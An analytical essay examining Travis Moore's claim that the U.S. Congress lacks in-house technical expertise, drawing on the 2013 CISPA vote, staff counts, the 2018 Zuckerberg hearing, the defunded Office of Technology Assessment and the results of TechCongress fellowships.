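# Travis Moore's argument that Congress lacks the technical capacity to legislate on technology

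## The 2013 cybersecurity vote and the argument Moore drew from it

Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, argues that the United States Congress employs too few technologists (people with training or experience in computing, engineering or a related field) to oversee technology companies or write sound laws on new technology. He describes this as a shortage of technical capacity, the ability of Congress to understand technology with its own people, without depending on outside interests. Roll Call's *Bridging Technology and Policy, One Fellow at a Time* reports that Moore worked for six years for Henry Waxman, a House Democrat from California, and spent the last two as legislative director, the aide in charge of policy work. After Waxman retired in January 2015, Moore founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that pays technologists to work in congressional offices for about a year.

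Moore usually explains the argument by describing how he had to advise Waxman on a cybersecurity bill in 2013. The story depends on how members of Congress make decisions.

### How a member decides

Congress has 535 voting members, who vote on far more subjects than any of them could study. In Hutton's *Why Congress can't handle the coming decade of tech problems*, Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls it an amateur legislature by nature. Anyone can win a seat without knowing anything about health policy or cybersecurity, so members need aides who know these subjects.

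House members have few staff to work on legislation. Each member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, and on average about seven of them work in the home district, as the House Office of Inspector General found in *Feasibility of Adjusting Statutory Limit on Number of Employees of Member Office* (2021). That leaves a full office with around eleven people in Washington to handle the press, the member's schedule, voters' letters and legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* sorts the jobs into five areas, only one of which covers legislation, policy and oversight. The legislative staff who work in that area research issues, draft bills and recommend how the member should vote. Because an office has so few of them, each covers several subjects, and whoever handles technology probably also handles banking or veterans' benefits.

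Personal offices can also draw on committee staff and congressional support agencies. Each party has its own committee staff, who know a narrower field in more depth and prepare bills before the whole chamber votes. The support agencies are nonpartisan and serve Congress as a whole. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings and answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office investigates how federal programmes work. A third agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, advised on science and technology until Congress defunded it in 1995. Kornberg and Kinsella (2023), in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, count all these people as in-house experts. They also cite a 2016 survey in which 81 per cent of senior aides called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had.

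### The vote of April 2013

The Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act was a bill to let companies and the government share information about cyberattacks. It shielded companies from lawsuits if they shared in good faith. A company that detects an intrusion has records of its network traffic, which may include details about its customers, so the customers' privacy depended heavily on what the company had to remove before sharing the records.

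Moore (2021), in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, described the vote as a tough one for Waxman. To make a recommendation, Moore needed to understand what counts as "personally identifiable information" (roughly, data that someone could tie to a particular person) and what it would mean for a company or the Department of Homeland Security to anonymise data. He looked for a colleague on Capitol Hill who could explain, found nobody, and went to a technology company's lobbyist.

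The public record supports the description "tough vote". The House passed the bill on 18 April by 288 to 127, with Waxman voting against it, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record, *Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act* (2013). Democrats split almost evenly, with 92 for and 98 against, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Passes Cybersecurity Bill After Adding Privacy Amendments* (2013). Democratic opponents thought the legal immunity was too broad and the privacy protection too weak. The bill also changed about half an hour before the final vote, when the House passed an amendment to have companies send their information to Homeland Security instead of the National Security Agency. Lawfare's *CISPA Passes in the House* singled out this amendment as the most notable change.

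Moore's two questions were central to the dispute. The bill that the House Intelligence Committee sent to the floor with its report, *Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act* (2013), let companies attach conditions to the information they shared, "including appropriate anonymization or minimization". The committee's report lists thirteen defined terms, and neither word is among them. According to a summary by the committee's Democrats, *The Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, H.R. 624*, companies "may" remove personal information, while the government must delete whatever it does not need to understand the threat. Four Democrats on the committee, including Adam Schiff, wanted an amendment requiring companies to make reasonable efforts to remove personal information unrelated to the threat, but the committee rejected it.

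Whether such a duty was fair depended partly on how hard it would be, technically, for companies to comply. In the same report, Schiff and the other three wrote that private-sector witnesses had told the committee in February that removing personal information was feasible and not onerous. One witness said they had never seen a usable package of threat intelligence that contained any.

Part of what Moore wanted to know was in print three days before the vote, in a document any House aide could open. This weakens his story somewhat, but he gave no date for his search, which may have come before the committee published. The witnesses also came from industry, as the lobbyist did, and being told that anonymising is easy would not have taught him what it involves, or when someone can still trace a stripped record back to a person. It is harder to judge whether the Congressional Research Service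 could have helped him. By 2015 it employed Eric Fischer, a senior specialist in science and technology, and Fischer and Logan (2015), *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, compared the bills that followed this one. Moore's testimony mentions no call to the agency, and it is unclear whether he would have got the same help two years earlier.

Moore also did not tell the committee which company the lobbyist worked for, what the advice was or whether it affected his recommendation. Waxman ended up opposing the bill, which its own Democratic supporters said was developed in close consultation with companies and trade groups. The episode is decent evidence that a House office depended on an interested party for an explanation, but no evidence that the party got the result it wanted.

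Moore has also given other accounts of how his idea began. In 2015 he told Roll Call that surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) was the trigger. FedScoop's *Congress needs more tech expertise. This fellowship is trying to help out* cites both the cybersecurity bill and the leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which came after the April vote. In Gabrielson (2016), *TechCongress fellowship aims to translate language between tech, legislative communities*, he also mentioned net neutrality, and said that on health care and education there were people in the building who could explain things. These accounts are compatible, and suggest that the 2013 vote is the clearest instance of a problem he met repeatedly. He may well have picked it out afterwards because it illustrates the point well.

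### The argument in five steps

Moore has never laid the argument out as a formal sequence, but his statements over a decade fit together as one.

1. Technology bears on every issue before Congress. In a 2015 Washington Post interview, which the Daily Herald carried as *Ex-Hill staffer aims to boost tech pipeline to Capitol Hill*, Moore had it as "virtually every issue"; by the time of New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021) the "virtually" had gone. This is partly observation and partly a judgement about how far the word "technology" stretches.
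2. Staff shape what members decide. Moore observed this directly, since recommending votes was his job. How much an aide's view counts will vary from one member to the next.
3. Almost no staff have technical training. This is an observation too, resting on Moore's own informal counts.
4. Offices therefore turn to interested parties. Moore observed it in his own case. The general claim is an inference, supported by what companies and campaign groups told him about the time they spend teaching staff the basics.
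5. Laws and oversight suffer as a result. This is inferred. Moore wrote in Lawfare's *Solving the Tech Deficit on Capitol Hill* that the two chambers "aren't up to the task" of understanding how technology is changing society.

Moore recalled a meeting in which an aide asked whether Congress could create more spectrum, the range of radio frequencies that phones and broadcasters share, without realising that it is a fixed physical thing. But blaming bad law on such ignorance assumes that members who understood more would decide differently. Kosar, who wants Congress to have more technical staff, gives a reason to doubt this in *GAO versus the ghost of OTA*. He argues that Congress works as an arena for bargaining between interests, which makes it not very receptive to evidence.

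The committee, for example, rejected the privacy amendment, which would have required companies to remove personal information, even though industry witnesses had said they could do so easily enough. A technologist on the committee's staff could have confirmed the testimony, but the majority already had that information. It is similarly unclear whether technical incompetence explains Hutton's main example of it, a failed bill by Senator Lindsey Graham to give the police access to encrypted devices. Security experts thought the bill would also help criminals and foreign spies get in. Graham may have misunderstood encryption, or he may have understood it well enough and cared more about police access. The fifth step is most plausible for an office like Waxman's in 2013, where the member had not settled on a position and the aide was trying to work out what the bill would do.

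### Counting the technologists

Moore has given three different figures for the third step of his argument. In February 2017 he told The Intercept that he knew of six people with relevant education among 15,000 congressional staff (*Congress May Lack Technical Expertise to Properly Investigate Russian Hacking*, 2017). An encyclopaedia entry, *TechCongress*, gives the same figure and cites press coverage going back to October 2015. In a 2018 Washington Post piece, excerpted as TechCongress' *Tech touches every issue. That's why Congress needs to keep up*, he wrote that he had found seven among 3,500 legislative staff. In his 2021 testimony, he put the number at fewer than twenty of nearly 3,500.

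| Date | Moore's description | Number | Out of | Share | Members of Congress per technologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–17 | "technology-related educational backgrounds" | 6 | 15,000 staff | 0.04% | 89 |
| 2018 | "formal technical training" | 7 | 3,500 legislative staff | 0.2% | 76 |
| 2021 | "backgrounds and training in technology" | fewer than 20 | nearly 3,500 legislative staff | under 0.6% | 27 or more |

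Between the first two rows, the share rises fivefold but the number of people rises by only one. Nearly all of the increase comes from changing the denominator from 15,000 to 3,500. The 15,000 includes press secretaries, schedulers and caseworkers, who aren't expected to have computer science degrees, so 3,500 is the fairer base for Moore's purposes. It also makes his case look less extreme. With 3,500 as the base throughout, the share roughly triples, from 0.17 per cent to a little under 0.6 per cent.

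Published versions have confused the two bases. Hutton reports that Moore's count had reached 20 by 2021 and calls this around 0.2 per cent of the workforce, which implies a workforce of about 10,000. The R Street Institute's *Congressional diversity and pay* reports that 10,356 House employees received an official pay survey in 2019. That total is close to Hutton's implied figure, but Moore was describing a different group. Hutton also dates the count of seven to Moore's years in Waxman's office. If that is right, the 2018 figure was at least three years old when it appeared.

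The numerator is even less certain, and Moore has been open about this, using the phrases "anecdotally", "I've found" and "at my best estimate". He was counting people he knew or had heard of, and such a count tends to miss people. It also depends on who qualifies as technical. When reporters at The Intercept reviewed the staff of the two intelligence committees, they found Bob Minehart, who had done technical work at the National Security Agency during several decades in intelligence, and Brett Freedman, a lawyer who had worked at the same agency. Freedman's role appeared purely legal, but Minehart is difficult to classify. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, doubted that even Minehart had the right background for working out who was behind a hack, though that is a much stricter test than having any technical background.

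Moore uses a looser standard elsewhere. He told FedScoop that TechCongress takes "a very broad view of what it means to be a technologist", and one of its 2017 fellows had been a technology editor at The Economist. A count of existing staff by that standard would surely be higher than six or seven.

No outside body seems to have published a comparable count. The closest check is a set of interviews by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, which found that many personal offices and committees already employ people trained in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. That category is wider than Moore's because it includes biologists and physicists. Yet none of the interviewees, who included members and aides, thought Congress had enough such expertise. In his 2021 testimony, Moore asked Congress to study its own staff and how they were hired, which suggests that he also wanted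 better data.

Moore's conclusion would hold even if his count were far too low. If he had missed four out of every five technologists in 2021, the true number would have been about a hundred, still under 3 per cent of legislative staff and fewer than one for every five members. The precise figures deserve little trust, and the last of them is out of date. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 30 of its former fellows alone had gone on to full-time jobs in Congress by December 2025. But only a very odd definition of "technical" would make the number of technologists large.

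### Whether outsiders can fill the gap

Having few technologists on staff would matter less if aides could get what they need by asking others. The Belfer Center acknowledges that Congress is "one of the most advised bodies in the world". Committees can summon leading experts to hearings, members can put questions to the support agencies or commission work from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and much advice arrives unrequested. Lobbyists are also a source of advice. They know their products and return calls quickly, and an aide who rings two with opposing interests will find out where they disagree. They do not always shade the truth in their own favour, since the industry witnesses of 2013 gave the bill's critics their best argument. Hiring a technologist in an office with 18 posts can also mean doing without somebody who knows tax law or immigration.

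Moore's answer, in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), is that for a branch of government "that expertise needs to live in-house". He gave his reasoning in a 2015 interview with the Daily Herald, where he complained that policymakers do not know enough to sift the recommendations lobbyists bring them. On this view, facts are easy to find, but an untrained aide cannot tell which to believe. Bellovin made the same point to The Intercept about evidence of hacking, saying that without independent experts, "all you can do is look at their reports" and see whether the analysts agree.

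This seems right within limits. Playing one lobbyist off against another works only when their interests conflict. On the 2013 bill, any company that shared data stood to gain from protection against lawsuits, so a second company might have given Moore the same advice. A campaign group would have given him a different view, but both accounts would have come from interested parties, and he would still have had no way to judge their technical claims.

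The reply doesn't settle where in Congress the expertise should sit, since a specialist at the Congressional Research Service and a committee aide are both in-house. Moore told FedScoop that he would like every committee to have a chief technologist, which would cost much less than having one for every member. It also matters whether such people stay. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, a study of Congress's declining capacity to legislate, says high turnover pushes members back towards lobbyists. Colleagues also need to know that these specialists exist. Moore's failed search for a technologist in 2013 does not prove that there were none. In 2021 he asked the House to set up a public register of fellows and of staff on loan from other agencies, listing each person's expertise, so that aides with questions like his would know whom to ask.

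## The 2018 Facebook hearing and the loss of expertise since the 1990s

Moore's argument reached a much larger audience in April 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first appeared before Congress. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had bought data on about 87 million Facebook users from an app developer. Two Senate committees jointly questioned Zuckerberg on 10 April, and a House committee questioned him the next day.

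In Roll Call's *Tech Fellowship Expands After Embarrassing Facebook Hearing* (2018), Moore complained that lawmakers "couldn't even agree on the definition of the problem", and blamed their poor grasp of how the platform works. In an early 2024 interview for the Bertelsmann Foundation's *BFF Spotlight*, he cited Senator Orrin Hatch's question about Facebook's business model at the hearing to illustrate why legislators need knowledgeable staff sitting behind them.

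### What Hatch was asking

In the short clip that circulated, Hatch, a Utah Republican, asks how Facebook can "sustain a business model" when its users pay nothing. Zuckerberg pauses and replies, "Senator, we run ads." Fortune (2018) listed the exchange among the day's highlights, and it became shorthand for a Congress that did not understand the internet.

The official record, published by the U.S. Congress, includes what Hatch said before he asked how a free Facebook paid for itself. He began by mocking people who professed shock that "companies like Facebook and Google share user data with advertisers". Free websites, he said, "extract value in some other way", which he thought acceptable if they were open about it. He then reminded Zuckerberg of saying, on a visit to Capitol Hill in 2010, that Facebook would always be free, and asked if that was still the aim. Hatch asked the funding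 question only after Zuckerberg said there would always be a free version. After the answer, Hatch warned that Congress tends to over-regulate after a scandal, and asked which changes in the law would help and which would not.

Hatch had therefore mentioned the advertisers himself just before asking. He almost certainly asked the question so that Zuckerberg would describe the bargain aloud and Hatch could then argue for transparency and light regulation. Some reporters took it that way at the time. Xconomy's *Zuckerberg Fields Senate Queries On Data Privacy, Russia, Mueller* called the questioning "friendly", and The Washington Times (2018) reported that Hatch had defended Facebook's business model. Feldman's *Orrin Hatch* (2018), on the news site Mediaite, quoted a tweet from the senator's office that afternoon: "Of course Facebook runs ads." The office had an obvious motive for saying that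 Hatch already knew this, but the transcript supports it.

Even Zach Graves, a policy analyst who wants Congress to rebuild its technical staff, told Harsha in *Convincing Congress to Remove its Tech Policy Blinders* that in context the famous line does "sort of" make sense. Hatch's response to Zuckerberg, "I see. That is great", leaves a little doubt about whether he already knew the answer. But even if he didn't, the exchange is poor evidence for Moore's argument, because it takes no technical expertise to know that Facebook carries advertisements.

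A better example came later in the same hearing, when Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether Facebook could track people's browsing after they had logged off. Zuckerberg said his team should follow up, then mentioned cookies (small files that let a website recognise a browser) and said that one could "probably correlate activity between sessions". Wicker settled for a written answer. Facebook later wrote that its servers automatically log a visit to any site carrying one of its features, such as the Like button. An aide who knew this could have handed Wicker a follow-up question while Zuckerberg was still testifying. The lack of one did little harm, though, because Wicker had asked a good question and got a reply on the record, and each senator had only five minutes.

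Moore complains that lawmakers could not agree on the problem, but political differences could also explain that. Will Rinehart, a technology policy analyst writing in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, concedes that some questions showed that senators misunderstood Facebook's core technology, but he also lists several pointed ones. Lindsey Graham pressed Zuckerberg on whether users had any real alternative to Facebook, Ted Cruz asked whether it was a neutral public forum, and Amy Klobuchar raised a bill on political advertising. These are separate problems, and senators with different politics would rank them differently even if they all understood the platform well.

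### The office that Congress closed

Moore said the hearings showed a weakness he had seen for six years as an aide. Others have done more to explain its origins. In his 2021 testimony, Moore blamed the narrow routes into congressional jobs and did not mention the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), although he had backed an attempt to revive it in 2018. Kosar, Graves, and Kornberg and Kinsella all argue that Congress once had more expertise and discarded some of it.

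Congress created the OTA in 1972, largely because members felt they depended too much on the executive branch for technical advice. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, quotes one congressman's complaint that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. Only a committee chair, the board or the director could request a study. The reports set out evidence and options without recommending a policy.

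In just over two decades, OTA staff produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. In Cato Unbound's *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap*, Kosar mentions studies of cholesterol screening for the elderly and of cheaper spacecraft. He describes a small group of in-house experts who relied heavily on outside researchers. According to Kornberg and Kinsella's Brennan Center report, OTA staff wrote a study of air pollution during the Clean Air Act debates and provided modelling to help two committees understand the effects of different provisions.

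All this cost $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped the office at 143 employees, but published headcounts range from 120 to around 200, probably because some include contractors.

The Republican majority that took over the House in 1995 wanted smaller government, and cutting Congress's own budget was a way to show it was serious. Critics of the OTA also said it duplicated other agencies' work, took too long, showed bias in some reports and served only a narrow group of members. Sasha Moss, a former House aide who wants the office back, concedes in *You have 48 hours to become a tech expert* that its reports could take years and could not keep up with the committees' schedules.

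Moss, an English major with legal training, took charge of her boss's House Judiciary work in 2015 and might need to master patent policy by Tuesday and antitrust law by Thursday. A two-year study would have been little use to her, or to Moore in 2013, unless it already existed. OTA staff also answered members' questions informally, which was much closer to what both aides wanted. Kosar suggests that a revived OTA should spend more time on such questions and less on long reports.

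### Staff cuts since 1989

The OTA's closure was a small part of a much larger reduction. Graves told Harsha how far committees and support agencies had shrunk since 1989, while the Brennan Center report mostly uses 1994 as its baseline. The most recent figures for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* by its acting head, Brown (2026).

| Staff | Period | Change | Source |
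|---|---|---|---|
| Support agencies together | 1989 to about 2019 | down about 40% | Harsha |
| Committees together | 1989 to about 2019 | down about 38% | Harsha |
| GAO | 1994 to 2015 | down nearly 35% | Brennan Center |
| Congressional Research Service | 1994 to 2015 | down more than 27% | Brennan Center |
| House science committee | 1994 to 2016 | down nearly 45% | Brennan Center |
| GAO | end of fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2027 request | down 10.2% | Brown |

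The decline has been uneven. The GAO had about 3,170 employees in 2020 and the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal 2025. That fell to 3,353 in 2026, and the request for 2027 would pay for 3,210, roughly the 2020 level. In the same request, Brown asked for 5.9 per cent more money because costs have risen while the budget has stayed flat.

An earlier proposal would have made much larger cuts. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reported that about 2,200 jobs were at risk and that the GAO might have to stop assessing technology. Congress instead kept the 2026 appropriation at the previous year's level.

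These percentages cover all staff, and most of the people who left were probably not technologists, since the support agencies work on much more than technology. The closure of the OTA and the shrinking of the House science committee are the losses most relevant to Moore's argument. The other losses matter because aides with fewer colleagues to consult have less time to learn about any subject, including technology.

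### The 2018 attempt to revive the OTA

On 8 June 2018, two months after Zuckerberg testified, the House voted 217 to 195 against an amendment that would have given the OTA $2.5 million to start again, as Nextgov's *Bid to revive Capitol Hill tech office fails* (2018) reported. Moore called this "a missed opportunity" and cited the Zuckerberg hearings as proof that Congress "isn't equipped to understand technology issues". Without its own expertise, he said, Congress would have to rely increasingly on the executive branch and interest groups.

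The sum was less than an eighth of what the OTA received in 1995, before allowing for inflation, so winning the vote would have restored only a small part of the old office. Fifteen Republicans voted for the funding, including Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee that had questioned Zuckerberg. Those who voted against it included Will Hurd, who chaired a subcommittee on information technology and had hosted one of Moore's fellows, and Darrell Issa, a former technology entrepreneur. A lack of interest in technology is unlikely to explain their votes, and both may have thought that other bodies could do the job better or more cheaply.

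FedScoop's *Attempt to reinstate the congressional technology office falls flat in House* described the amendment as a "near-annual" effort. Its supporters tried again the following year, and the House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final law included no money for the office. A bipartisan bill to restart the office under a new name, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill's Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*, also failed to revive it. *OTA Revival Hits A Wall* (2019), an article posted by Rep. Casten's office, reported that by December 2019 only a few members at a House science committee hearing seemed committed to a full revival. It also described broad support for better technical advice of some kind.

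### Pay and turnover

In his 2021 testimony, Moore gave a different reason for the shortage of technologists. He said new staff typically get in through family connections or campaign work, then have to get through an unpaid internship and live on a salary of $28,000. His own father, who had worked in the Senate, helped him get started. Moore said plenty of technologists were available. His programme had received 865 applications in a year, and some applicants were willing to take six-figure pay cuts.

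A pay cut of that size is more than three times the $28,000 salary, which gives some idea of the gap with private-sector pay. The applications show that technologists will accept such a cut for a year, but they are weaker evidence that the same people would stay for ten. The gap is probably widest for the most sought-after specialists. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, published in June 2026, notes that companies such as Google and Nvidia offer salaries and stock that Congress could not match.

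The $28,000 figure is also out of date for the House. Later in 2021 the House allowed aides to earn more than members, which mainly helps to keep senior staff. In 2022 Speaker Nancy Pelosi set a minimum salary of $45,000, about 60 per cent above Moore's figure, but her order did not cover the Senate. The Brennan Center report, published after both changes, still attributed high turnover among congressional staff partly to inadequate pay.

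Turnover especially damages technical knowledge because an office with one specialist loses all of it when that person leaves. A support agency is less vulnerable because its experts tend to stay for years and keep their jobs when a member retires or loses an election.

### Whether more experts would change anything

Senior aides say they need more help, and only about a quarter of those in the 2016 survey were very satisfied with the expertise they could get. But the questions were about policy expertise in general, and some of the others were probably fairly satisfied. The survey also predates the largest recent attempt to fix the problem.

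That attempt began in 2019, when the GAO set up a science and technology team at Congress's direction. The team grew from 49 people to 129 in 2022 and 157 by August 2023, according to the Brennan Center report. Transformer puts it at more than 100 in 2026. Before the team existed, the GAO had produced 16 technology assessments in 17 years. Brown lists 44 assessments since 2019, including some still under way, on subjects from fusion energy to forensic algorithms.

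The team had 157 people, more than the OTA's cap of 143. Kosar nevertheless told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement. One reason may be that the team does more than assess technology. GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)* says it also oversees federal science programmes, writes guides to managing complex projects and applies data science to audits. The OTA's employees did little besides assess technology, and many contractors helped them. Graves thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

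Another problem, which Moore met in 2013, is not knowing whom to call. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration, as summarised by the American Institute of Physics, found a "modest gap" in connecting Congress with leading scientists. People interviewed for the study wanted a standing roster of experts. The GAO now runs weekly information sessions for congressional staff, and in fiscal 2025 it answered more than 640 requests from members for technical assistance, though 218 of those concerned appropriations law rather than technology.

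Rinehart doubts that any of this would change how members behave. He draws on the political scientists Gary Lee Malecha and Daniel Reagan to argue that rolling news and social media have pushed congressional offices towards communication and away from policy analysis. His example is a hearing with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at which several Republicans alleged that search results were biased against conservatives. Critics took this as proof that the members did not understand search engines. Rinehart thinks the better question is why politicians would care so much about how they appear on Google. If members use hearings to get attention, a better briefing on search algorithms might not change their questions much. He cautions that his points are not "slam dunks against the OTA" and says that reviving it would be a marginal change at best.

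Graves describes the same shift from policy staff to communications and constituent services, yet concludes that Congress should invest more in expertise. The disagreement depends partly on where the experts would work. A member who receives a bigger office budget can spend it on a press secretary, so Rinehart's argument is a serious objection to giving members more money in the hope that they hire technologists. It is weaker against a support agency, because members can't reassign the agency's staff to writing press releases. Members could still ignore the agency's work, but their aides seem inclined to trust it. According to a study cited in the Brennan Center report, even the most ideological aides trusted support agencies twice as much as outside groups that shared their views.

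There is less direct evidence that expertise improves laws. The same report cites a finding that bills using the language of research were 82 per cent more likely to become law. But sponsors who are serious about passing a bill probably also put more work into its evidence, so this could easily be correlation rather than causation.

The report's accounts of particular failures are more useful. In 2009 Congress passed a law to digitise medical records but did not address how hospitals would share them, which slowed a $30 billion programme. No member seems to have gained publicity from that omission, so ignorance or haste is the likelier explanation. Congress also spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011 on a "virtual" border fence of sensors and cameras that did not work properly. There were signs of trouble by 2007, when Boeing, the contractor, was assuring Congress that the technology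 was proven. A technologist on committee staff might well have challenged that claim, though members who wanted to look tough on the border had reasons not to.

Congress's failure to pass a major privacy law after the Facebook hearings is harder to explain by ignorance alone. The Benton Institute's *Knowledge Gap Hinders Ability of Congress to Regulate Silicon Valley* describes a "vast knowledge gap" in the hearings, but also notes that Congress regularly declares emergencies over issues such as gun violence and then passes no major legislation. Few people would blame the lack of gun legislation on members not understanding guns.

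Incentives also help explain why Congress lacks this knowledge. Kosar told Transformer that Congress can make its support agencies any size it likes and that the money involved is a negligible share of federal spending. But voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more.

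## The fellowships as a test of Moore's remedy

Few members of Congress want to argue for more staff, so Moore set out to supply technologists at no cost to Congress. He believes many technologists would serve if they had a way in. In his 2021 testimony, he argued that the usual routes into congressional jobs give experienced engineers no clear way to enter mid-career.

The 865 applications Moore cited as proof of their willingness covered several programmes. TechCongress ran three kinds of fellowship around that time, and he told New America that each round drew 200 to 300 applications. That was still far more than it had places for.

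Moore took the model from health policy. As an aide, he once helped a constituent who was falling into gaps in Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, and an expert was on hand to guide him. TechCongress' *New ideas for an old institution*, an extract from the trade magazine FCW, traces his idea to a health policy fellowship run by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Moore took his first meetings in January 2015 and expected money by spring. It arrived in November, after he had raised about $8,000 from the public and a newspaper profile of him had impressed foundations, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by one of his funders.

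### How a fellowship works

Applicants need to understand how technology works, but they don't need a technical degree. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes two tracks, one of about 11 months for people with two to six years' experience and one of about 13 months for those with eight or more. According to the *Selection Timeline*, reviewers score applications with the names removed, and the best candidates go through two interviews and a reference check. Moore told New America that, besides technical ability, he wants people who work well in teams, have a plan for using the fellowship in their careers and can explain to a member of Congress how, say, a mobile phone stores and receives data.

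Fellows start in January with three weeks of orientation, where they learn how a bill becomes law, how to write a memo and how to plan a hearing. TechCongress (2026) also took that year's class to the Congressional Research Service, so those fellows at least know whom to call there.

Fellows then spend several weeks interviewing with offices and largely choose where to go. *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech*, TechCongress' excerpt of a Washington Monthly article, cites Moore as saying that one year the average fellow had offers from eight offices. TechCongress pays the fellow's stipend, so these offers show that offices want a free technologist, but they are much weaker evidence of whether an office would pay for one.

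TechCongress promises to serve the two parties equally, and it comes fairly close. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 placements, of which eight are with Democrats, six are with Republicans, and one is with the House Appropriations Committee, with no party given.

### How many fellows stay

Moore first planned for technologists to work on hard problems for a year and then return to industry. After a few classes, he decided that they were leaving just as they became useful. He told Siegel Family Endowment that a fellow who produces one unit of value in the first year can produce three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. By those figures, a fellow who stays for four years produces as much as 40 who leave after one. Moore can't have measured this, but it explains why he turned the fellowship into a route to permanent jobs.

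Roll Call reported that TechCongress had placed 140 people by February 2026. Two months earlier, TechCongress said 35 had moved into full-time congressional jobs, including five from the 2025 class. That is 25 per cent of the 140, but the 140 includes fellows who had only just arrived. It is 27 per cent of the 130 placed by the end of 2025.

The figure of 35 is more likely a running total of alumni who have become staffers than a count of those still in the job, although the announcement describes all 35 as "serving as staffers". TechCongress (2025) had counted 30 alumni who had made the move by June, and in December it added five newcomers without subtracting anyone who had left.

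Thirty-five people would be 1 per cent of the nearly 3,500 legislative staff, well above Moore's 2021 estimate of fewer than 20 technologists of every kind. The comparison overstates the programme's effect if some of the 35 have since left, and his earlier figure already included some former fellows. Even so, TechCongress has probably supplied a large share of the few technologists on the legislative staff, but it looks well short of Moore's target of about 60 technologists on staff by 2026, enough to have one present whenever Congress discusses policy.

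Where fellows go when they leave is less clear. TechCongress' *About Us* says that over two-thirds stay in the "public sector". Its application page says that about a third stay in government, a third go to think tanks and civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. The two claims agree only if think tanks and civil society groups count as the public sector.

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that Moore told Politico two-thirds of fellows would like to stay in Congress and just under a third are able to. So roughly half of those who want to stay cannot, even after a year of making contacts there. If getting in were the main obstacle, far more of them should be able to stay. Moore attributed the problem to a "resource crunch", and blamed tight staff budgets and the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment.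 The fellowship solves the problem of entry that he described in 2021, but it can't create the salaries that would let more fellows stay.

### The 2018 evaluation

TechCongress commissioned a consultant, David Shorr, to evaluate its first three classes, and the Ford Foundation paid for the work. In *Our first three years*, Shorr describes the evaluation as a look at the encounter between two professional cultures. He interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior aides (four Democrats and three Republicans) who supervised them. Half of the fellows were only in their third month. He did not interview offices that had never hosted a fellow, so there is no comparison group.

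TechCongress published the full text, in which Shorr writes that he was not looking for weaknesses as a typical evaluation would, and that he put suggested corrections in a separate, confidential report. The published version is therefore a useful account of what fellows do, but readers can't tell from it whether Congress makes better laws because of them.

Most of the fellows' work was not lawmaking. Seven of the ten mentioned writing letters to agencies or companies, six mentioned preparing hearings, and only two mentioned working on bills. They learned quickly, and most could take on serious work within two months. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required.

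The fellows' work in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors is most directly relevant to Moore's argument. Fellows and supervisors both told Shorr that it helped to have someone in the room who could check technical claims, and he describes the fellows as "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". Moore had nobody to do this for him in 2013. This work is also the best answer to the objection that Congress already gets plenty of advice, because the fellow's job in these meetings is to work out which advice to believe.

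Some fellows had doubts. One of those with the most policy experience attributed their success more to being an activist than to being a technologist. Another worried about overconfidence on technical subjects outside their own field, which is a real risk when an office relies on one technologist to answer questions about everything from drones to encryption.

Moore has since pointed to other signs of progress. He told Siegel that the Senate Judiciary Committee held four hearings on technology in the two years before Zuckerberg testified, and 11 in the first months of the Congress that began in 2023. He also thought members had a more thoughtful exchange with the Facebook whistleblower in 2021 than with Zuckerberg. But technology was a much bigger political subject by then, and a whistleblower wants to answer the questions, so we can't learn much about the fellows from either comparison.

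### The digital service pilot

The origins of the House Digital Service, a team that builds software for House offices, are a better test of what fellows added beyond what Congress would have done anyway. In March 2019 the Democratic majority leader, Steny Hoyer, announced that he and the Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, wanted a digital service for Congress like the one in the executive branch. Congress still had no such team a year later, when the pandemic sent staff home. TechCongress designed a one-off fellowship in under six weeks. The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress hosted the fellows and lent them to the House's technical offices.

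*The Congressional Digital Service Pilot Report* (Bogan, Prokop and colleagues, 2022), the fellows' own account, credits congressional staff with starting two of the tools that fellows helped with. Members used to introduce bills by dropping paper into a wooden box called the hopper. Staff of the House Clerk built an electronic version over a weekend in April 2020, about two months before the fellowship began, and a fellow later worked on improvements. Quill, a tool for signing letters electronically, grew out of a program that an aide to Senator Jack Reed had written years earlier. Two fellows helped introduce it to House offices and gave feedback on its features. Another fellow gave information security advice to the office that helps members deal with whistleblowers.

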